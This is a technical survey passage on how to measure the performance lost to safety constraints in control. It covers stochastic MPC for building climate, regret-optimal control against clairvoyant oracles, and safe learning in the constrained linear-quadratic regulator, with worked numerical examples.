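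One might try to separate the two by running the controller without a margin. Let $E(\alpha)$ be the energy used by stochastic MPC with violation probability $\alpha$, and $E_{\text{PB}}$ the energy used by the performance bound. Then

$$E(\alpha)-E_{\text{PB}}=\underbrace{\big(E(\alpha)-E(50\%)\big)}_{\text{adding the margin}}+\underbrace{\big(E(50\%)-E_{\text{PB}}\big)}_{\text{the remaining gap}} .$$

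The second term underestimates the loss from bad forecasts, because a controller without a margin violates the limits more often, which saves energy. Suppose the perfect-forecast bound uses 100 units of energy, the controller without a margin uses 108 with 200 kelvin-hours of violation, and adding the margin raises this to 120 with 60 kelvin-hours. The margin accounts for 12 of the 20 extra units. The other 8 are attributed to bad forecasts, but that figure would be higher if the controller without a margin had kept the room as comfortable as the bound does.

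Oldewurtel and colleagues tested the effect of forecast quality directly by replacing the weather service's forecasts with the assumption that the last 24 hours would repeat. Stochastic MPC then used clearly more energy in all six cases. Violations increased clearly in two cases, stayed the same in two and fell slightly in two, so the extra energy generally didn't improve comfort.

Part of the gap comes from the planning horizon rather than the forecasts. The bound is computed with a seven-day horizon, while the real controllers plan one day ahead. The researchers chose 24 hours because, for most of the heating and cooling systems, a perfectly informed controller with that horizon came within 5% of the bound on average. A gap of a few percent could therefore remain even with a perfect one-day forecast.

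The gap leaves out other difficulties of a real building. In the main simulations, both MPC controllers had an exact model of the building, measured every temperature perfectly and knew in advance how much heat people and equipment would produce. Oldewurtel and colleagues tested one building with errors of 10% or 15% in the controller's values for properties such as insulation, building mass and windows. Energy use changed by at most 4% and the amount of violation by at most 9%. They changed one kind of property at a time, so a model with errors in several kinds at once might do worse.

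### The price of stricter limits

Running stochastic MPC with different values of $\alpha$ gives a curve of energy use against comfort violations. The building, weather, forecasts and algorithm stay the same, so the curve shows how much extra energy that controller uses because of a stricter limit. For an office in Lugano, Oldewurtel and colleagues found that cutting violations from 70 to 40 kelvin-hours a year took 10% more energy, or about a third of a percent per kelvin-hour. This ratio is a coarse approximation of the Lagrange multiplier from the first section.

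The 2012 paper gives an additional energy use of 10% without specifying the baseline, while Oldewurtel and colleagues describe the same increase as "10% above PB" (the performance bound). If that means 10% of the bound's energy use, and the controller already used 30% more than the bound, the increase would be only about 8% of the controller's own energy use.

The curve can't show how much performance a hard constraint sacrifices, because a normally distributed error has no maximum and the required margin grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero. At some point the tightened upper limit would fall below the tightened lower one, leaving no feasible solution. The controllers avoid this by allowing violations in the calculation at a very high penalty.

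Trade-off curves also make comparisons between controllers fairer, because comparing them at the same level of violation avoids mistaking a looser limit for better control. Oldewurtel and colleagues plotted these curves for January 2007, tuning deterministic MPC by manually narrowing its comfort range. With suitable settings, both deterministic and stochastic MPC balanced energy use and comfort better than rule-based control, and stochastic MPC did best. Deterministic MPC's many violations in the full-year tests were therefore partly due to the lack of such a margin in its comfort range.

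The electricity needed to avoid each kelvin-hour can change greatly along the curve. Liebeskind and colleagues gave their MPC controllers exact forecasts, so forecast errors did not affect the result. In their 192-square-metre house, avoiding one kelvin-hour took roughly 0.1 to 0.6 kWh while the limits were loosely enforced. Moving from the largest weight in their main series to a hard limit took about 13 kWh per kelvin-hour avoided. The 10% from Lugano is therefore a poor guide to how much electricity it would take to avoid another 30 kelvin-hours.

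### Newer benchmarks

The results from Liebeskind and colleagues also show that the assessment of a strict comfort limit depends on the baseline. Their MPC controller with a hard limit used 2.30 kWh per square metre over two weeks and had 4.3 kelvin-hours of violation. It couldn't avoid violations entirely, even with exact forecasts, because some tests started outside the comfort range and the house had no cooling.

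| Baseline | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) | Energy use with the hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating off | 0 | 2,390 | 2.30 kWh/m² more |
| MPC with a soft limit (weight of 2) | 2.16 | 6.5 | 7% more |
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.1 | 8% less |

Someone choosing how strictly to enforce comfort needs the 7% figure. For the owner of a conventional controller, the 8% saving means that an upgrade could both improve comfort and reduce energy use, at least with perfect forecasts.

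Studies of even the same building can model "present practice" differently. In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, Shi and Jones (2026) simulated the same house as Liebeskind and colleagues but reported a saving of 32% instead of 8%, with 36% less violation. Their conventional controller kept the house at 20.5°C when it was unoccupied, although the lower comfort limit then was 16°C. Liebeskind and colleagues set their conventional controller to aim 0.2 K above whichever lower limit applied, so it already saved energy while people were out. The test periods and comfort limits also differed, but Liebeskind and colleagues' stronger baseline probably explains much of the difference in savings.

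Shi and Jones let the user set a budget for comfort violations, and the controller relaxes or tightens its temperature limits according to how much of the budget it has used. This lets us measure the effect of forecast errors at nearly constant comfort. With a budget of about 27 kelvin-hours over two weeks, switching from low to high forecast errors raised energy use by about 1%. Raising the budget to 67 kelvin-hours lowered energy use by about 3%. Neither forecast was perfect, but in this house the budget affected energy use more than the difference between the two forecasts did.

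*Emissions and electricity costs of residential PV-battery systems* (2026), a study of homes with solar panels and batteries, compares versions of MPC that rely on forecasts with one that receives the actual values for the next 24 hours. The paper presents the perfect-forecast version as a reference for that planning method and notes that it "is not a bound on all forecast-based policies". A controller with a perfect 24-hour forecast might empty the battery just before an expensive day that the forecast doesn't cover, and a cautious controller with an imperfect forecast could then do better. The paper's wording is more careful than "ultimate bound", and the same caveat would apply to the building studies if their horizons of six or seven days were too short.

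### Whether practice has changed

Rule-based control is still a reasonable stand-in for present practice. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on tests in real buildings and found that the industry had not widely adopted either method. They considered the test procedures potentially unreliable in 71% of the demonstrations. In the rest, cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings.

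The baseline was a large part of the problem. Researchers can rarely run the old and new controllers in identical buildings under the same weather, so some measure the new controller and simulate the old one as the baseline. Khabbazi and colleagues found that these studies reported larger savings than those that measured both, though there were too few such studies for a firm statistical test. They suggest that errors in the simulated building can be as large as the savings themselves, and that researchers may unintentionally tune the simulation to make the old controller look worse.

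In *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control?* (2026), Pritoni, Kim and colleagues report that some companies now sell predictive control for buildings, but adoption remains limited. In four Californian projects, MPC cut the energy costs of the equipment it controlled by 10% to 70%. Designing each controller took weeks to months, and the systems often needed continued attention from specialists, which the paper calls the "PhD-in-the-loop" problem. In 2012, Oldewurtel and colleagues had already identified the difficulty and cost of modelling individual buildings as a main obstacle.

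## Controllers that know the future: separating foresight from safety

The building researchers used their perfect-forecast controller only to judge other controllers. In *regret-optimal control*, engineers design the controller itself to minimize its worst-case performance gap to an oracle that knows the future. The oracle's foresight can make the remaining gap large even when safety limits don't reduce performance. The usual oracle also ignores those limits, so the gap is easily mistaken for the performance lost to safety.

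### A one-step example

Suppose a controller takes one action $u$, and a disturbance $w$ then moves the system to the state $x=u+w$. The disturbance has mean zero and always lies between −1 and 1. The penalty is $x^2+u^2$, which increases with distance from the target at zero and with effort. The safety limit is $|x|\le 1$.

A clairvoyant controller knows $w$ and minimises $(u+w)^2+u^2$. Setting the derivative, $2(u+w)+2u$, to zero gives $u=-w/2$. The state is then $w/2$, well within the limit, and the penalty is $w^2/2$.

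A *causal* controller uses only past and present information, so here it must act before $w$ arrives. Its expected penalty is $2u^2+\mathbb E[w^2]$, because the term containing $uw$ averages to zero. The best action is therefore $u=0$, which gives a penalty of $w^2$, twice the clairvoyant's.

Removing the safety limit wouldn't help, because $u=0$ is the best action even without it. The limit rules out every other action, since each would break it for some disturbance. The whole gap of $w^2/2$ comes from the lack of foresight rather than from the safety limit. A sensor that measured $w$ in time would close the gap.

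### The clairvoyant's formula

The same calculation works for a linear system over many steps. Let $x$, $u$ and $w$ now list all the states, actions and disturbances in the run. Linearity means that $x=Fu+Gw$, where $F$ describes the effect of each action on later states and $G$ does the same for disturbances. With weights $Q$ on the states and $R$ on the actions, the penalty is

$$
\begin{aligned}
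J(u,w)&=x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru\\
&=u^\top(R+F^\top QF)u+2u^\top F^\top QGw+w^\top G^\top QGw .
\end{aligned}
$$

Setting the gradient with respect to $u$ to zero gives $(R+F^\top QF)u+F^\top QGw=0$, so the clairvoyant's actions are

$$u^*=-(R+F^\top QF)^{-1}F^\top QG\,w .$$

If every action carries some penalty, the matrix in brackets is positive definite and this minimum is unique. With all four matrices equal to 1, the formula gives $-w/2$. The controller's foresight comes from $F^\top$. Actions affect only later states, so the non-zero entries of $F$ lie below the diagonal. Transposing $F$ moves them above it, which makes earlier actions depend on later disturbances.

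Completing the square gives the regret of any other sequence of actions:

$$J(u,w)-J(u^*,w)=(u-u^*)^\top(R+F^\top QF)(u-u^*).$$

Regret is a weighted squared distance from the clairvoyant controller's actions, a form that *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses to design controllers for uncertain disturbance distributions. A causal controller will usually be some distance from those actions, with or without safety limits.

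### Minimising the worst-case gap

Control theory has two older design criteria. An $H_2$ controller minimises the average penalty for an assumed kind of random disturbance, and an $H_\infty$ controller minimises the worst-case penalty. Goel and Hassibi (2021), in *Regret-optimal Estimation and Control*, instead look for the causal controller that minimises

$$\sup_{w\ne0}\frac{J(u,w)-J(u^*,w)}{\|w\|^2},$$

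where $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of squared disturbances, called their energy. Dividing by it makes large and small disturbances comparable, since doubling $w$ quadruples the regret of a linear controller. To solve the problem, Goel and Hassibi construct a second system with twice as many states. The ordinary $H_\infty$ controller for that system is the regret-optimal controller for the original one.

The main argument for this baseline is that it needs no assumption about where disturbances come from. The clairvoyant's penalty is a lower bound for every controller under every disturbance. Many learning papers instead use the best fixed controller from some class, but that controller may perform badly, for example when disturbances alternate between random noise and an adversarial pattern. A regret guarantee also limits the penalty to the clairvoyant's plus an allowance, so the limit is lower when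 the disturbance is easy to handle.

The resulting controllers can also perform well. Goel and Hassibi tested theirs on a simulated inverted pendulum. Under Gaussian noise, it came close to the $H_2$ controller, which is designed for such noise. Under a sawtooth disturbance, it beat both the $H_2$ and $H_\infty$ controllers, with about a tenth of the $H_\infty$ controller's penalty. Under sine waves, it stayed close to the clairvoyant controller, while the $H_\infty$ controller's penalty was about a hundred times higher.

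### Adding hard limits

Goel and Hassibi's method has no safety limits. Martin, Furieri and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control with Minimal Regret*, added them for linear controllers. The difficulty is that each action affects later states, which in turn affect later actions, so the states depend on the controller's settings in a non-convex way. Martin and colleagues therefore optimise the *closed-loop responses*, two matrices that give the states and actions directly from the disturbances:

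$$x=\Phi_x w,\qquad u=\Phi_u w,\qquad \Phi_x=F\Phi_u+G .$$

The last equation expresses the system's dynamics and is linear in the unknown matrices. Requiring zeros above the diagonal keeps the controller from using future disturbances. Without that requirement, the same optimisation produces the clairvoyant controller.

Each safety limit must hold for every disturbance in a given set. Suppose a limit is $a^\top w\le h$, where $a$ depends on the responses, and every component of $w$ lies between −1 and 1. The worst disturbance makes the left side equal to $\sum_i|a_i|$, so the single condition $\sum_i|a_i|\le h$ replaces infinitely many. For other sets with flat sides, linear-programming duality also reduces infinitely many conditions to finitely many. The regret has the form $w^\top\Delta w$, and its largest value for disturbances with energy up to 1 is the largest eigenvalue of $\Delta$.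 Minimising that eigenvalue under the safety conditions is a convex problem that standard software can solve.

Didier, Sieber and Zeilinger (2022), in *A System Level Approach to Regret Optimal Control*, developed a similar method. They also considered disturbances limited at each step rather than in total energy. For these, the method is approximate, but the regret bound it computes is within a factor of $2/\pi$ of the optimal one.

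Martin and colleagues compared their controller with $H_2$ and $H_\infty$ controllers under the same hard limits. The simulated system had three state variables and two inputs, and each run lasted 30 steps. In the stable version, states had to stay within ±3 and actions within ±2. For the unstable version, they loosened both limits to ±10 because the problem was otherwise infeasible. The table gives each controller's penalty relative to the best of the three.

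| System and disturbance | $H_2$ (average) | $H_\infty$ (worst case) | Regret-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, Gaussian noise | Best | +21% | +11% |
| Stable, random between 0.5 and 1 | +63% | Over +100% | Best |
| Stable, sine wave | +58% | Over +100% | Best |
| Stable, worst case | +18% | Best | +8% |
| Unstable, Gaussian noise | Best | Over +100% | +52% |
| Unstable, random between 0.5 and 1 | +37% | +10% | Best |
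| Unstable, sine wave | +39% | +13% | Best |
| Unstable, worst case | Over +100% | Best | +27% |

The regret-optimal controller looks like a good choice for someone who can't predict the kind of disturbance, though on the unstable system it gives up a lot of performance if the noise turns out to be Gaussian. The safety guarantee doesn't fully cover the Gaussian tests, because it assumes disturbances within ±1 and about a third of standard Gaussian values fall outside that range.

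All three controllers obey the same limits, so these percentages don't measure how much safety reduces performance. To measure that, one could remove the limits from the optimisation, solve it again and compare the causal controllers with and without limits. Neither would have foresight, so foresight would not affect the comparison. Martin and colleagues did not include this comparison.

### Whether the oracle should obey the limits

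Their method can also make the clairvoyant obey the limits. Even then, the gap reflects the effect of the limits as well as the value of foresight, because foresight changes how much a limit raises the penalty. The next table gives expected penalties under different limits in the one-step example, with $w$ equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1.

| Limit | Causal controller | Unconstrained clairvoyant | Safe clairvoyant |
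|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| State between −1 and 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| State at most 0.8 | 0.413 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Action between −0.25 and 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.188 |

If the state may not exceed 0.8, the causal controller must choose $u=-0.2$ in case $w$ turns out to be 1, which raises its expected penalty by 0.08. The clairvoyant's state never exceeds 0.5, so the limit does not affect it. The gap between the two controllers is therefore 0.247 whether or not the clairvoyant must obey the limit, and about a third of that gap comes from the limit's effect on the causal controller.

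The limit on actions has the opposite effect. The causal controller takes no action anyway, so the limit doesn't affect it, but the clairvoyant can no longer offset large disturbances. The gap to the safe clairvoyant therefore shrinks from 0.167 to 0.146. If the state had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5, no causal controller could keep it there, but the clairvoyant would do so without losing any performance.

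Without safety limits, one linear clairvoyant controller is best for every disturbance. With limits, Martin and colleagues note that there may be no such controller, so they compute one safe clairvoyant with the lowest average penalty and another with the lowest worst-case penalty. A clairvoyant that solved a new constrained problem for each disturbance would be best every time, but its response would generally be nonlinear, and their convex method relies on linearity. Each of their safe clairvoyants is therefore the best safe linear policy with foresight by its own measure, and another safe controller could do better than it under some disturbances.

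### Imitating the clairvoyant

The choice of oracle also affects controller design. Martin, Furieri and colleagues (2022), in *Follow the Clairvoyant*, train a controller to imitate the oracle's states and actions instead of matching its penalty. Their imitation loss is

$$(x-x^*)^\top Q(x-x^*)+(u-u^*)^\top R(u-u^*).$$

They prove that for an unconstrained clairvoyant this loss equals the regret under every disturbance, even if the imitating controller must obey limits. This holds because both controllers face the same $w$, so $x-x^*=F(u-u^*)$, and substituting this into the loss gives the squared distance derived earlier. In the one-step example, the loss and the regret are both $w^2/2$.

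The equality generally fails when limits restrict the oracle. With actions limited to ±0.25 and $w=1$, the safe clairvoyant chooses −0.25 and has a penalty of 0.625. The causal controller's penalty is 1, so its regret is 0.375, but its imitation loss is only 0.125. The limit keeps the oracle from reaching the point where the gradient is zero, so the regret includes a first-order term that the imitation loss lacks.

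In their first experiment, with the unstable system and limits of ±10, the safe clairvoyant controller never reached its limits, so it was identical to the unconstrained one. Comparing the two would show no performance loss from safety, however much the limits degrade a causal controller's performance.

They then tightened the action limit to ±5 and used a safe oracle that was given only the next five disturbances. The regret-optimal controller's penalty was almost 10% higher on average than the imitator's. This is consistent with its design, which minimises the largest regret rather than the average. The 1,000 test disturbances were also selected to push the oracle close to its limits, where Martin and colleagues expected imitation to help most.

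### Buying foresight

Some machines can measure disturbances in advance, such as wind turbines that detect approaching gusts with laser sensors and car suspensions that scan the road ahead. In *Regret of H∞ Preview Controllers*, Liu and Seiler (2026) study controllers that receive measurements of the present disturbance and the next $p$. For linear systems without safety limits, they prove that the smallest achievable worst-case regret falls to zero as $p$ grows, and in their numerical example it falls quickly. The clairvoyant controller gives less weight to more distant disturbances, so a controller loses little without measurements of those.

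The gap here comes from missing foresight, since preview alone can remove it. With safety limits, however much preview a controller had, its gap to an unconstrained controller with full foresight would be at least as large as the performance that a controller with full foresight loses by obeying the limits.

Researchers can also weaken the oracle. *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems* (2026) uses an oracle with access to only the next $k$ disturbances. Reducing $k$ cannot improve the oracle's performance, so it cannot increase the regret of a given controller. A regret figure is therefore hard to interpret without the value of $k$.

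### Oracles that also know the true system

The only advantage the clairvoyants have had so far over the causal controller is foresight, because both knew the system's dynamics. In *Regret Optimal Control for Uncertain Stochastic Systems*, Martin, Furieri and colleagues (2023) use a clairvoyant that also knows the true dynamics when the causal controller doesn't. The gap between them then reflects the causal controller's ignorance of the dynamics as well as its lack of foresight.

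Nobody can compute this oracle for the real system, so the method samples many possible systems, computes the oracle for each and minimises the largest regret across the sample. With enough samples, the regret bound and the safety limits hold with high confidence for all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of systems, so the hard constraint becomes a chance constraint over possible systems.

In the paper's example, a mass on a spring with uncertain stiffness and damping, one of the paper's formulas requires about 15,300 samples to cover 95% of systems with 90% confidence. Making the controller respond the same way at every step reduced this to about 1,650 and raised the guaranteed regret by at most 9%. The controller often outperformed a worst-case design, even under the most harmful disturbances. However, the experiment had no safety limits, so none of the controller's regret came from enforcing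 them.

A simpler option is an oracle based on the *nominal* model, the designer's best guess. In *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline*, Liu and Seiler (2025) replaced the nominal oracle from their earlier work because it can underestimate regret. Suppose the one-step system is $x=bu+w$, with a best guess of $b=1$. An oracle that knows $b$ has a penalty of $w^2/(1+b^2)$. If $b$ is really 2, the causal controller's regret is $0.8w^2$, but measured against the nominal baseline, it is $0.5w^2$. If $b$ is really 0.5, the true regret is $0.2w^2$, so the nominal baseline overestimates it.

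Low regret does not show that a controller is safe either. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) proves, for a system with an unknown parameter, that regret can grow arbitrarily slowly while the largest deviation has no bound. Conversely, the controller with the best possible guarantee on the largest deviation can have regret that grows linearly with time. In the paper's example, one small disturbance moves the state and the controller never moves it back, so the state stays within safe bounds but the penalty keeps accumulating.

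### How far MPC falls short of an ideal solution

*On the accuracy of the model predictive control method* (Angelov, Domínguez Corella and Veliov, 2022) bounds the distance between MPC's actions and states and those of an ideal solution computed from perfect information. The bound depends on the average error in forecasts, measurements and numerical solutions, so an occasional large error has little effect on it. For some problems, the distance is at most proportional to this average. For others, including those where the best control jumps between extremes, it can grow with the square root of the average, so cutting the errors a hundredfold may cut the distance only tenfold.

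Both solutions obey the same limits on actions, so the bound measures the effect of errors, not the performance lost to those limits. In the paper's spacecraft example, MPC had to stop the craft's unwanted rotation with limited thrust. Re-planning 960 times instead of 160 lowered the penalty from 1.32 to 0.62 under the same thrust limit, which means that much of the original gap was not due to the limit.

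Yi and Lestas (2026), in *LiFT-MPC*, derive an exact formula for a linear system whose penalty depends on changing electricity prices. Their ideal solution knows all the prices in advance. The gap is

$$J_{\text{MPC}}-J_{\text{ideal}}=\sum_t\psi_t^\top H\psi_t,$$

where $\psi_t$ is the difference between MPC's action and the one the ideal controller would take from the same state, and $H$ is a fixed weighting matrix. This is the earlier squared distance, written step by step. Forecast errors and MPC's shorter planning horizon produce all of it, because the theory contains no limits on states or actions.

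Yi and Lestas then simulated a large battery trading electricity in New South Wales in 2023 and 2024. The ideal controller earned 56.8 million Australian dollars and ordinary MPC earned 0.56 million, about 1% as much. Using news reports to correct the price forecasts raised MPC's earnings to 2.59 million. The battery reached its power limit about as often as before, so the improvement probably came from better timing.

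In the simulation, the battery did have limits on power and stored energy, which Yi and Lestas enforced by clipping any action that exceeded them. Their formula doesn't cover this clipping, and it describes the full penalty rather than trading income. The hundredfold gap therefore can't show how much the battery's limits cost. Estimating that would require running the same MPC with the same forecasts under looser limits.

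## Linear systems with unknown dynamics: which safe controllers to compete with

No learner can match a clairvoyant oracle, because experience doesn't reveal future noise. Researchers who study learning therefore usually choose a baseline that knows the system but not the future. They must also decide which safe policies that baseline may choose from. They have made this choice in several ways for the *constrained linear-quadratic problem*, and the results look very different depending on which policies they allow.

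In one dimension, the state follows

$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t+w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the action and $w_t$ is random noise that averages zero. Each step adds a penalty of $qx_t^2+ru_t^2$. For a heated room, $x_t$ could be the deviation from the desired temperature and $u_t$ the amount of heating or cooling. The learner doesn't know $a$ and $b$, but it must keep the state within limits while it estimates them. It starts with enough prior knowledge to act safely at first. Its regret after $T$ steps is its total penalty minus the baseline's.

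### The best safe linear controller

*Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu et al., 2019) uses the best safe linear controller as its baseline. This controller must keep states and actions within their limits for every sequence of bounded disturbances, and its actions may depend linearly on the whole history of states. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das et al., 2021) uses a simpler class of controllers, $u_t=-Kx_t$, in which the action is a fixed linear function of the current state.

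The main argument for these classes is tractability. A formula gives the best controller for a known system without limits, but Li and colleagues note that with limits there is no efficient way to compute the best policy, even when the designer knows the system exactly. They argue that a learner should aim for what a designer could achieve with perfect knowledge of the model. If the baseline were a policy that nobody could compute, regret would combine the loss from not knowing the system with the loss from being unable to solve the problem. Linear controllers avoid this because optimising the closed-loop responses, as in the previous section, makes finding the best safe one a convex problem. But it doesn't follow that the best safe linear controller is close to the best safe policy.

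Dean and colleagues let a safe controller add bounded random noise to its actions, estimate the model from the resulting data, and then design a final controller with a margin for the remaining error. After $N$ steps of learning, the final controller's relative excess penalty is at most about $C/\sqrt N+M$, where $C$ depends on the system and $M$ is the relative increase in penalty from planning against stricter limits. $M$ falls to zero once the model is accurate enough if the baseline stays clear of its limits, but it is positive for any model error if the baseline reaches them. In a simulated example, the method produced no controller for model errors of 0.05 or more, but $M$ was close to zero for errors of 0.03 or less.

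The theorem by Dean and colleagues covers only the final controller, not the penalty during learning, although later papers credit them with a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$. A learner could reach that rate by exploring for $T^{2/3}$ steps and then using the final controller, if $M$ shrinks as fast as the model error.

Li and colleagues prove regret of order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a learner that keeps improving its controller during operation. Switching between two controllers can violate the safety constraints even if each is safe on its own, because the state still reflects the old controller's actions. Their algorithm therefore changes the controller gradually and passes through an intermediate one that meets both the old and the new safety conditions.

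### The comparison with robust MPC

An engineer might object that the natural competitor is robust MPC, which can respond nonlinearly near a limit. Li and colleagues reply with a result about *tube MPC*, in the version that Mayne and colleagues published in 2005. This controller plans a path for an imaginary system without noise, under tightened limits. A fixed linear controller with gain $K_0$ then keeps the real state close to the planned path:

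$$u_t=\bar u_t-K_0(x_t-\bar x_t),$$

where $\bar x_t$ and $\bar u_t$ are the planned state and action. The planner may choose any starting point for the imaginary system within a certain distance of the real state. Once the real state is near the target, the cheapest plan is to start at the target and do nothing, so $\bar x_t$ and $\bar u_t$ are both zero. What remains is $u_t=-K_0x_t$, an ordinary linear controller.

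Li and colleagues prove that the long-run average penalty of this scheme equals that of its fixed linear controller, $K_0$. The scheme requires $K_0$ to be safe, so it can't beat the best safe linear controller in the long run. Their regret bound therefore also holds against this scheme.

The proof covers only schemes that bring the state close to the target exponentially fast, so other kinds of robust MPC might do better. A long-run average also leaves out the start of the run, where tube MPC has an advantage because it can safely bring the system back from distant states where the linear controller would break a limit. Linear controllers may also compare well only because this form of MPC is weak.

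### Two weaknesses of linear controllers

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, argue that the best safe linear controller can be far worse than the best safe policy. They limit the expected next state:

$$D_L\le ax_t+bu_t\le D_U,\qquad D_L<0<D_U.$$

If the noise is bounded, this is equivalent to a hard limit on the actual state, shifted by the largest possible noise. The formulation also allows unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, which would eventually violate any hard limit on the actual state.

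A linear controller responds equally strongly to positive and negative states, even when the limits are asymmetric. Suppose $a=b=q=r=1$, the noise is uniform with variance 1 (between about −1.73 and 1.73), and the expected next state may not fall below −0.1. The upper limit of 10 is too distant to matter. The controller $u=-Kx$ moves the expected next state to $(1-K)x$, which ranges equally far above and below zero. To respect the lower limit, it must therefore correct positive states more strongly than necessary. The best safe linear controller has $K\approx0.945$ and an average penalty of 1.90 per step. Tube MPC would do no better. A controller that used $K=0.618$ and corrected its action only when the expected next state would otherwise fall below −0.1 would have an average penalty of 1.71.

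With unbounded noise, the class shrinks to a single controller. The expected next state under $u=-Kx$ is $(a-bK)x$, and the noise can make $x$ arbitrarily large. It therefore stays within fixed limits for every $x$ only if $a-bK=0$, so $K=a/b$. This controller makes the expected next state zero at every step, however much effort that takes and however loose the limits are.

The loss from this is easy to calculate for $a=b=q=r=1$ and noise with variance 1. Under $u=-Kx$, the state follows $x_{t+1}=(1-K)x_t+w_t$, so its long-run variance $v$ satisfies $v=(1-K)^2v+1$. The average penalty is $(1+K^2)v$, or

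$$J(K)=\frac{1+K^2}{1-(1-K)^2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $K^2+K-1=0$, so the unconstrained optimum has $K\approx0.618$ and an average penalty of 1.618. The only safe linear controller has $K=1$ and an average penalty of 2.

A safe learner with an average penalty of 1.65 is 2% worse than the unconstrained optimum but 17.5% better than the only safe linear controller. Over 10,000 steps, its regret is about 320 against the unconstrained optimum and −3,500 against the linear controller. Regret can be negative because the learner, unlike the linear baseline, may use nonlinear policies. Negative regret doesn't mean that the learner has outperformed every safe policy that knows the system.

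### Truncated linear controllers

Schiffer and Janson (2025), in the second part of *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, use a stronger baseline. A *truncated linear controller* acts linearly until that would break a limit, and then chooses the action that puts the expected next state exactly on the limit:

$$
u=\begin{cases}
-Kx & \text{if } D_L\le(a-bK)x\le D_U,\\[2pt]
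(D_U-ax)/b & \text{if } (a-bK)x>D_U,\\[2pt]
(D_L-ax)/b & \text{if } (a-bK)x<D_L.
\end{cases}
$$

This class consists of linear controllers with a safety filter that uses the true values of $a$ and $b$. It includes every safe linear controller, so its best member performs at least as well as the best safe linear controller. It also removes both weaknesses, since the controller can respond differently at each limit and doesn't need $K=a/b$ to stay safe under unbounded noise. The class is still tractable in one dimension, because finding its best member only requires a search over one number, $K$.

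If the noise in the example is Gaussian and the expected next state must stay between −0.6 and 0.6, the truncated controller with $K=0.618$ has an average penalty of about 1.639.

| Baseline | Average penalty | Learner with a penalty of 1.65 | Regret over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained optimum | 1.618 | 2% worse | 320 |
| Truncated controller | 1.639 | 0.7% worse | About 110 |
| Only safe linear controller | 2 | 17.5% better | −3,500 |

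The linear controller's penalty is 2 partly because the controller must be certain to stay safe. Schiffer and Janson require the baseline to be safe with probability 1 but allow the learner a very small chance of failure, because noisy data can't establish $a$ and $b$ with certainty. They call this mismatch slightly unfair but expect that giving the baseline a similar allowance would barely change its performance. That is plausible for truncated controllers, but not for linear ones. If a linear controller is allowed a 5% chance of breaking the ±0.6 limits over 1,000 steps, $K$ can fall from 1 to about 0.854, which lowers the average penalty from 2 to 1.77.

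The limit on the expected state can also be stricter than what the user wanted. Suppose the real requirement is that the actual state stay within ±4.66 for 1,000 steps with 95% probability. Over that many steps, there is at most a 5% chance that Gaussian noise ever exceeds 4.06 in either direction, so limiting the expected state to ±0.6 is enough. But the unconstrained optimum already meets the original requirement, with less than a 2% chance of leaving the range. The original requirement therefore does not worsen performance, and both the 1.639 and the 2 result from the stricter limit on the expected state.

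### How limits can speed up learning

Schiffer and Janson found that safety constraints can help a learner estimate the system. This is surprising because a safe learner has to keep a margin for errors in its model, which could slow it down.

A learner that always uses $u=-Kx$ observes $x_{t+1}=(a-bK)x_t+w_t$, so it can estimate $a-bK$ but not $a$ and $b$ separately. With $K=0.618$, for instance, a system with $a=b=1$ behaves exactly like one with $a=1.309$ and $b=1.5$. Learners usually solve this by adding random variation to their actions, which raises the penalty.

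A truncated controller follows a different formula at a limit, and data from both formulas together let the learner estimate $a$ and $b$ separately. In the example, with limits of ±0.6, the controller is at a limit in about one step out of seven. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration" because the learner gets this variation in the data by staying safe.

This changes how fast regret grows. Suppose a learner explores for $N$ steps, which leaves a model error of about $1/\sqrt N$. Near a limit it needs a margin proportional to that error, which increases the penalty by a proportional amount at each later step. Total regret is then roughly

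$$N+\frac{T}{\sqrt N},$$

ignoring constants. This is smallest when $N$ is of order $T^{2/3}$, which makes the regret of order $T^{2/3}$ too. If the limits often change the learner's actions, the model error falls as $1/\sqrt t$ without further exploration. Adding up $1/\sqrt t$ over $T$ steps gives about $2\sqrt T$.

The 2024 paper proves regret of order $\sqrt T$ when the noise is large enough to often push the state to a limit, and of order $T^{2/3}$ otherwise. Its results hold for truncated controllers and other classes whose performance changes smoothly with the model and the starting state. The 2025 paper reaches $\sqrt T$ for truncated controllers even when the noise is small. With small noise, its algorithm explores for $\sqrt T$ steps, which leaves a model error of about $T^{-1/4}$, and then uses nearly the best unconstrained controller. It corrects at most a fraction $T^{-1/4}$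 of its actions for safety, and each correction adds at most about $T^{-1/4}$ to the penalty, so the corrections add at most about $\sqrt T$ in total. The model error also adds about $\sqrt T$, because the penalty near an unconstrained optimum rises only with the square of the error.

No algorithm can improve on this rate in general, because very loose limits make the problem effectively unconstrained, and earlier work proved that regret of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable in the unconstrained problem. Faster learning reduces only the loss from not knowing the dynamics. In the example, limits of ±0.6 help the learner estimate $a$ and $b$, but the truncated controller's penalty is still 1.3% above the unconstrained optimum.

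### Many dimensions and chance constraints

Schiffer and Janson's results cover only one state variable and one action. With more dimensions, a single action may not bring the expected state back within its limits, so truncation may not work. In *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026) achieve $\sqrt T$ regret for the constrained linear-quadratic problem in many dimensions, but they use a different constraint and return to a linear baseline.

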